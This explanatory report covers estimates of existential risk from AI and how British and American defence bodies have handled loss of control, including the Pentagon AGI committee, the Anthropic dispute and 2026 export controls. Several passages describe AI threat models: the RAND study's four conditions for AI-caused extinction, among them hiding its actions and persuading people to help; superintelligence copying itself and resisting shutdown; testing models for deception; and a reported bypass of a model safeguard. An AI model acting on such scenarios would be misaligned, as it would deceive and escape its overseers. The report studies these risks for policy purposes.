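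This calculation leaves out other possibilities, such as progress that falls between the two descriptions, or starts slowly and accelerates after 2030. The 10 and 2 per cent are also medians, and a weighted average of medians can differ from the median of the experts' weighted averages. If three experts answered 0, 2 and 6 per cent for slow progress and, in the same order, 20, 3 and 10 per cent for rapid progress, the medians would be 2 and 10, as in the real survey, and the calculation would again give 4.4 per cent. But if each expert used the reader's weights, their totals would be 6, 2.3 and 7.2 per cent, with a median of 6.

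The 4.4 per cent is also not a probability of extinction. It includes mass death from which the survivors might recover, and excludes permanent disempowerment without mass death. It could therefore be higher or lower than the same reader's estimate of existential risk.

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold, and its AI experts gave 12 per cent, more than the 2026 panel gave even for rapid progress. Estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked. The two groups contain different people, and the effective altruism movement was very well represented in the first, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

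Some panel members expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before a tenth of humanity could die. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The superforecasters' low figures for extinction therefore do not come from a general belief that AI will be safe.

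### Percentages and odds

All of these forecasts depend on people being able to tell a small probability from a very small one. The institute tested whether the public can do this and published the results in 2023 with those of the tournament.

It first asked 912 college graduates, recruited through an online service, to give probabilities as percentages. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. The AI estimate was between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent, and Karger briefly wondered whether the tournament had been worthwhile.

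The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, asking them to complete the phrase "1 in X". It gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including the chance of tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which was 600,000 times smaller than the first estimate.

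People who think 2 per cent and 1 in 30 million are both reasonable answers probably don't have a probability in mind. They may only mean that extinction is unlikely, and choose a number that sounds small in the format they are given. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who was head of the US Federal Trade Commission when she told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent.

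The lower figures are not necessarily better. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the test cannot show which mattered more. When it later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000.

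Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet repeated the test on superforecasters or experts. Both groups would probably be more consistent, since superforecasters work with probabilities regularly and many of the experts already had firm views. But the drop among the public was so large that even a far smaller drop among experts would matter. If a change of format made experts' estimates 100 times smaller, 3 per cent would become 3 in 10,000. The AI Impacts surveys also asked for percentages, and many respondents had hardly thought about the subject, so those respondents may have been as susceptible to this effect as the graduates.

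### An audience that chose to come

Who takes part can matter as much as the format. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, was the speaker. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put objections to him on stage.

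About 180 people attended Soares's talk at Harvard, and 89 answered the survey both before and after it. The main question was nearly the same as one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for which the median answer was 5 per cent. In the Harvard audience, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range even before the talk, so the talk cannot explain the difference. The most likely reason is that people who spend an evening on a book with that title are already worried.

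The question also differed in two ways. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which makes a bad outcome easier to imagine. They had people choose from seven ranges, five of them above 20 per cent, instead of writing in a number. Someone who believed the risk was 1 in 30 million had to tick "under 5%", as did someone who thought it was 4 per cent.

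After the event, the median estimate rose to the 60 to 80 per cent range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The increase shows that an hour of argument can influence newcomers, at least briefly, but it is not evidence that the speaker was right. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

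Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed. The two years between the surveys may account for some of the difference, but reporting either figure as "the view at Harvard" would mislead readers.

### What the public fears and what it wants

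Polls of the wider public also give very different impressions, depending on what they ask. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, published *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It asked 300 Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and about a quarter included AI, robots or computers. This is a good way to learn what comes to mind unprompted, but it doesn't measure awareness, because someone who knows the argument about AI well but thinks nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are more dangerous would count as unaware. With a sample of 300, the figure could also easily be off by five percentage points.

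People are more likely to cite AI as a threat when a survey suggests it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause the end of the human race, with no date given. AI ranked seventh of nine possible causes, and 70 per cent said the same of nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities found less concern that year when it asked about specific periods. Two-thirds of its respondents thought extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46 per cent thought so for the next 50 years. When they had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI.

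The public is sometimes less worried than the specialists. In Wave 9 of the expert panel, members of the public gave a 35 per cent chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, about half the superforecasters' figure.

These questions don't measure what people want done. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for government action on AI. It found that 70 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, while 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. Support for a slowdown is not a measure of concern about extinction. People may want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs or dislike the companies, and some people who take extinction seriously oppose a slowdown because they expect China to continue. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 polling, about half of Americans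 supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and a quarter opposed one, though most thought there was no real chance of extinction within ten years.

Experts and forecasters can also support action without thinking the risk is high. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share of both, although they put the chance that it would cause extinction this century at 0.38 per cent. They placed AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks.

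## How have British defence institutions treated the risk?

Britain's Ministry of Defence acknowledged existential risk from AI in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The executive summary of its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) commits the ministry to a broad view of AI's implications, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". Section 5.3, on future security policy, repeats the phrase.

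### What the ministry promised in 2022

The strategy is mostly a plan for adopting AI quickly. In the foreword, Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, complained that people too often speak of AI as a potential threat, and said the danger lay in what adversaries might do with it. The passage on existential risks comes near the end, in a chapter on shaping global AI development.

Section 5.3 does connect the phrase to some planned work. The ministry would adapt its risk management to the uncertainty. It would help two bodies at the centre of government think through AI's strategic consequences, using wargames, scenario studies and red-teaming, in which one group plays the opponent or looks for weaknesses in a plan. It would also learn how industries such as finance limit shocks in fast, competitive conditions. Stock exchanges, for instance, suspend trading when prices fall too far too quickly.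 Armed forces might want a similar safeguard if automated systems on two sides began reacting to each other.

The dangers the ministry describes in this chapter come from people using AI, or from faults and misunderstandings. Deepfakes could paralyse national decision-making, somebody could develop new weapons of mass destruction, and a crisis could escalate at machine speed. In the passage closest to loss of control, the ministry warns that humans may be less involved in military operations, or even have less control over them, and that this could lead to "spirals of violence and escalation". The ministry is describing a war between states that escalates out of control, rather than an AI system with goals of its own.

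The statement in Section 5.3.1 that "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat" seems to contradict the promise, but both can be true. Military planners often use "threat" for an actor with the ability and intention to do harm, and "risk" for anything that might go badly. A flood is a risk but not a threat, and AI could be the same. The next sentence is about adversaries who exploit AI, which supports this reading. But in the main argument for existential risk, an AI system could itself behave like an adversary. A ministry that regards AI only as something people use has no obvious place for that possibility in its planning.

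In the chapter's firmest promise, the ministry undertakes to maintain "human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows AI in early warning, communications or planning as long as a politician makes the final decision. A prime minister could have full political control and still act on a false alarm from faulty software. The promise usefully rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does little about the other routes to catastrophe.

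Neither passage on existential risks defines the term, estimates a probability or names a unit to consider the risks. The ministry's immediate priorities were better-organised data, a new Defence AI Centre, a policy on safe and responsible use, and plans for developing the technology. It set up no dedicated programme on existential risks under any of these priorities.

The defence passages do not name a cause of the risk, but the government's earlier civilian policy did. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. Wallace called the defence strategy a key element of the national strategy. The national strategy's sentence on AGI does not say how bad the result might be, whereas the defence passages allow for the worst.

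### The researchers behind the wording

The phrase came partly from outside the ministry. A week after the strategy was published, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues responded to it in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, and at two research centres with similar interests, including CSER in Cambridge. They had commented on parts of earlier drafts and listed the words about existential risks among the commitments that reflected their recommendations.

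The phrase is weaker evidence of what defence officials believed because people who already worried about existential risk had advised the ministry, and the ministry accepted a sentence that they wanted. Officials still had to approve it and could have removed a word as dramatic as "existential", but they may have approved it because they saw no downside.

Whittlestone and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the ministry would recognise extreme risks in practice, since finding them takes different expertise from managing immediate ones. They asked for an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, with experts in such risks and in policy foresight, and offered to help. They also recommended the "three lines" model that many companies use, in which one group manages a risk, a second oversees the first, and a third checks both independently.

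The other main worry for Whittlestone and colleagues was speed, because the ministry wanted to adopt AI "at pace" but its safety rules dated from a time when software was more predictable. They thought defence might sometimes need "strategic patience", and asked the ministry to say in advance when the risks of using AI would outweigh the benefits. They were particularly concerned about weapons and command systems.

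### Outside scrutiny

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. That December, a month after the government hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, the committee told ministers to "proceed with caution" and asked them, among other things, to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, ministers replied that the Ministry of Defence's approach was already cautious, and pointed to their promise of human political control over nuclear weapons. That promise allows some AI in nuclear systems, so it falls short of the prohibition the committee wanted. Ministers added that the ministry's priority was to maximise military capability against adversaries who were unlikely to be as responsible.

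In March 2024 the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office commissioned a short study of how military AI might create risks and opportunities at the level of whole states. They said they wanted to fill a gap, because much of the earlier research had dealt with battlefield tactics or with non-military subjects such as AI safety. The study, RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), includes possible catastrophic risks from AGI among the issues it lists. The departments wanted to know more about strategic risks and planned further work to inform British diplomacy, but the commission doesn't show that they shared the concern about AGI. They had asked for an initial survey, which would have been incomplete without AGI whether or not its readers thought AGI likely.

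The House of Commons Defence Committee later examined the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, including how ready the ministry was to use AI and who was responsible for what.

### Concern grows elsewhere in government

During 2025 and 2026, British officials spoke much more openly about losing control of AI, but most of them worked outside defence. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told security officials in February 2025 that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In the same speech he renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, so he was rejecting the doomsayers' pessimism more than their research questions.

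Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, was more direct that year. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) quotes him on the need to study "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario and that AI might never "mean" to cause harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm. He was describing AI as something MI5 might have to defend the country against, which goes beyond the ministry's 2022 view.

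Ministers gave Parliament similar assurances. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd answered for the technology department that much about superintelligence was uncertain but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was testing advanced models for deception and the ability to copy themselves. The same month, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the technology department kept a register of AI risks, which covered defence and included loss-of-control scenarios.

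The register may explain some of the defence ministry's silence. If the technology department keeps it and the AI Security Institute tests the models, the ministry can reasonably leave most of the subject to them. Some of the ministry's own scenario work may also be secret. But the arrangement is weak because the ministry buys and uses AI for some of the most dangerous purposes in government, and the institute does not decide how a military headquarters will use the models it tests.

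When defence ministers spoke about control of AI, they often meant control by Britain. In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked about the risk of a few foreign countries having all the most advanced AI. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2026), in *National Security*, replied that this made it harder for Britain to obtain the capabilities it wanted while keeping its independence. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes a related fear in Westminster that the United States could use a "kill switch" to cut off systems that British forces rely on. A government could end its dependence on foreign AI by building its own models, but it might still be unable to control a superintelligence.

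### The armed forces in 2026

On 10 June 2026, the Defence Secretary, the head of the armed forces and three other senior leaders, including the Chief of Defence Nuclear, told all Ministry of Defence staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. "The stakes could not be higher", they wrote in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), referring to the loss of military advantage. They mentioned neither existential risk nor loss of control. Some of the planned actions bear on safety. The ministry would explore with the AI Security Institute how to evaluate any model rapidly, produce regular briefings on the most advanced AI, and assess how AI changes the risks of deterrence. It also wanted American frontier models available at every level of secrecy as soon as possible.

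Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, was more candid in a speech the same day. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) admitted to being "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and to slightly, secretly hoping that AI progress would reach a limit. He did not say which of the doomsters' claims had swayed him. He then set aside the debate about predictions and argued for much faster adoption, because the side that adopts technology sooner will win.

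Knighton announced a task force that reports directly to him and can bypass many of the ministry's rules on hiring and spending. Its four projects are combining intelligence from many sources, mapping radio and radar signals, automating military planning, and building swarms of AI drones. He accepted that this carried risk and said that "the greater the opportunity, the greater the risks we should be prepared to run". That rule is sensible when the worst result is wasted money or a lost drone, but it works badly for existential risks, because nobody can recover from the bad outcome.

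He also promised an advisory group of outside experts, including technical and ethical experts, with help from the Prime Minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung. The group resembles the panel that Whittlestone and colleagues had requested four years earlier, but Knighton presented it as support for expanding the use of AI and did not ask it to look for extreme risks.

The existential wording of 2022 therefore still stands, but the ministry has not developed it. The ministry had planned to refresh the strategy after two years, in mid-2024. In January 2026 Pollard was still citing the original in answers to Parliament, and in June Knighton promised a new version later in the year. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's separate report on responsible AI, expressly leaves aside the wider impacts of adopting AI. The letter and speech of June 2026 are weak evidence that the ministry has lost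 interest, since both aimed to persuade people to use AI more and so were unlikely to discuss extinction. The replacement strategy will be a better test, because the ministry will have to decide whether to keep the wording.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further than his defence ministers. On 30 November he read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute's experts believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, and planned to put this at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw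 a line in the sand*).

That week a radio interviewer asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an expert who lay awake over the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it", he replied (LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). He immediately added that in the long run Britain could reduce the risks only by building AI itself, according to its own values. On 2 December he announced a contract to help the defence ministry run AI on the front line, and the new Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, promised to go "even further and faster" in backing British technology companies (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*).

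Burnham had done much the same, signing agreements on military AI with Ukraine in August and the United States in September. This is not strictly a contradiction, because a government can want more software that finds targets without wanting a superintelligence. But the government's spending on military AI doesn't show whether it takes loss of control seriously. Its spending on the AI Security Institute is more relevant. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

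### Des Browne's case for a ban

The strongest warning from anyone who has run the Ministry of Defence came from Lord Browne, who was Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008 and later worked on nuclear disarmament. In 2026, as he was retiring from the House of Lords, the London defence think tank RUSI published his article *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A note under the article says the views are his own and not those of RUSI or any other institution.

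Browne had long believed that nuclear war was the greatest danger to humanity, and he now thinks superintelligence is a danger on the same scale. His main reason is that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, and would be a "threat actor" in its own right rather than an instrument. The ministry's 2022 sentence left out this possibility. He adds that the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck, even though nuclear weapons stay under human command.

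Browne also recalls the first atomic test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. According to Browne, AI scientists now say the opposite, because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

The comparison shows that superintelligence lacks a similar risk calculation, but it proves less than Browne suggests. The physicists could calculate the danger because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can do the same for superintelligence, so nobody has shown that the risk is either negligible or high. Browne knows from experience how governments handle weapons that could destroy them, and how near they have come to using those weapons by mistake. But on whether people could control a superintelligence, he relies on Hinton, Bengio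 and the heads of the AI companies, so his article is not independent evidence on that question.

Browne wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. He signed the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition. He argues that the AI Security Institute cannot protect the country because it only does research and tests models that companies choose to submit. A British law would have some immediate effect, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work abroad. His plan therefore depends on the global ban, and he expects other governments to agree because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government that thinks its own scientists could control superintelligence has a reason to refuse.

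No serving defence leader is known to have answered Browne directly. The best reply comes from Knighton's speech, though he was discussing military AI generally and did not mention a ban. Knighton argued that Britain's adversaries will use AI in illegal and unethical ways, so the West must stay ahead of them and control access to its best models. By that reasoning, the states most likely to obey Browne's proposed ban are those that pose the least threat to others.

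This is a strong argument against giving up military AI, but Browne did not propose that. Knighton said that even if progress stopped, the tools already available could transform warfare. If so, Britain could forgo superintelligence and still have the planning software and drone swarms that his task force is building. His argument is stronger against a ban that an enemy might secretly break, and Browne does not explain how inspectors would detect a hidden project.

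## How have the Pentagon and other armed forces treated the risk?

Britain's Ministry of Defence chose to write about existential risk in 2022, but the Pentagon is legally required to consider AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AGI. The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the U.S. Congress's annual defence act, and the FY2026 act became law on 18 December 2025.

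### The steering committee on AGI

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, lead the committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of each service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report their findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, and the committee's mandate ends that December. Congress gave it six duties:

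1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI beyond today's, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and for reducing the risks.
2. Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new kinds of chip.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails against misuse and an assessment of people's ability to override it.
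6. Find ways to defend against adversaries who use advanced AI, including AGI.

The third and sixth duties concern AGI as a rival's weapon, while the first, fourth and fifth mainly concern it as a capability that the Pentagon will acquire. The duties barely address AGI as a danger in itself. Congress came closest when it asked for guardrails that "maintain, to the extent practical, appropriate human decision making" and raised the matter of overriding AI. Giving commanders the ability to cancel an AI system's bad plan would meet that concern, but the main argument for existential risk involves a system that resists being overridden. Congress defined existential risk in the U.S. Code in 2022 but did not use the term here. The committee could still consider loss of control under "risk mitigation".

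Much of the section matches the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July. The members, the deadlines and most of the technologies to study are the same. But Rounds called his panel the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". He wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, including ideas for funding it through loans and purchase commitments. He asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" without saying what they should prevent, did not mention overriding AI, and set no schedule of meetings.

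Congress made the final version more cautious than Rounds's bill. It also made it vaguer by removing the definition of AGI, so the committee can now decide what counts as AGI.

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had even set it up, and no later announcement is known. This may mean little, since Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and its members already have very demanding jobs. Basumallik and colleagues fear that the members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the harder arguments. They calculated that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

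At least one senator has tried to keep the Pentagon's attention on the risk. In March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request a briefing within 60 days. His letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is mostly about China. Banks asked whether recursive self-improvement could happen and give one country an enduring lead, treating it as a matter of competition rather than a way humans might lose control of AI. By June he was more concerned about self-improvement itself. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) describes a second letter, in which he urged federal agencies testing advanced models to consider the risk of AI that improves itself without human intervention.

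### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Researchers at RAND, a think tank that helped to develop American nuclear strategy during the cold war, have studied extinction more directly. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, proposed the project himself, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon was worried. He describes the 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

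Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that probability forecasts were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They examined three routes to extinction.

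- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. Humanity is too dispersed to target, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent. AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
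- **Climate change.** People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, however, and a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year.

The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He says extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it.

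The study usefully replaces a vague fear with specific obstacles, but it covers only part of existential risk. A nuclear war that left a million survivors permanently under AI control would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction in the study. The first of the four conditions is also doubtful, because in Connor Leahy's example, AI systems capture all of the sun's light without having to want anyone dead. A superintelligence might also find a fourth route that nobody has thought of, though researchers could not test such a method until someone described it.

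Vermeer rejects halting AI development, because its benefits matter to people and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgement about values, which the three scenarios do little to support or weaken. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and more research on AI safety.

### An "AI-first" military

While Congress was asking for a plan for AGI, Hegseth was trying to deploy existing AI as fast as possible. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the department had released its AI Acceleration Strategy on 12 January, and that the remaining question was how to scale the technology to more than three million users. The strategy aims for an "AI-first" fighting force. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*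 that it calls for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down.

Hegseth's memorandum also mentions alignment, which is rare in a defence document. It tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is probably true of software that fills in travel forms, but the sentence is not limited to such software. The comparison cannot be right for every system, because the harm from imperfect alignment depends on what the system can do.

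Much of the Pentagon's AI use so far has been ordinary office work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI models, with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon added two more models in August, and that OpenAI's version would support planning, logistics and administration with unclassified data. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, up to two million people use the portal each week, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used any AI at the Pentagon before. This shows how quickly a military can adopt AI, but an official who feared superintelligence could still use a chatbot for paperwork.

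Official policy still leaves decisions to people. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon's strategy documents present AI as support for personnel, while military leaders remain responsible. The main rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. It can be enough for someone to assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials normally review such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days.

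The people responsible for carrying out this policy have had little support. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

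The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. Responsible AI here is mainly about reliability and oversight, so full staffing would not have meant the Pentagon was working on existential risk. But monitoring is important for both, because people have to notice that a system is misbehaving before they can correct it.

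Congress has ordered a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the assessments are not due until January 2028. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly that the Pentagon has shown far less urgency about the dangers of military AI than about using it.

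### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's most public fight over the control of AI was with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer with models on classified government networks. It refused to let anyone use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" and argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

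On 27 February 2026 Hegseth and President Trump announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and that the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. tportal's Croatian report *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija* says that by May the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks.

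Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation under one law "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that she found the government had punished the company for its public criticism and misunderstood how its technology works. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's motives did not matter. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. In mid-November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills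 Kramer was still warning federal contractors, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), that relying on Claude exposed them to legal risk.

Neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerns extinction, and the dispute is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon fears losing control of AI. Someone could take existential risk seriously and still want an elected government to decide how the army uses its software. An army also has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order in battle.

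The appeals court's reasoning may nevertheless affect safety. The court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the legal sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that trained a model to refuse a task that the Pentagon had authorised but the developer considered catastrophically dangerous. Developers that want military contracts therefore have a reason to train their models to refuse fewer tasks.

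### The security measures of 2026

In June the government tried to speed up its use of the most advanced models and then briefly forced two of them off the market. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could obtain such models quickly. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, used its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

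Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on that basis. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly backed putting national security first, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls completely, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

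The directive was about misuse, specifically foreigners using the models for cyberattacks. It is still relevant to loss of control because it showed that the government could get a leading model withdrawn worldwide at very short notice. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the government did so with a secret letter and no warning. A government might need that power in an emergency, but an order to a company works only while the company can still switch the model off.

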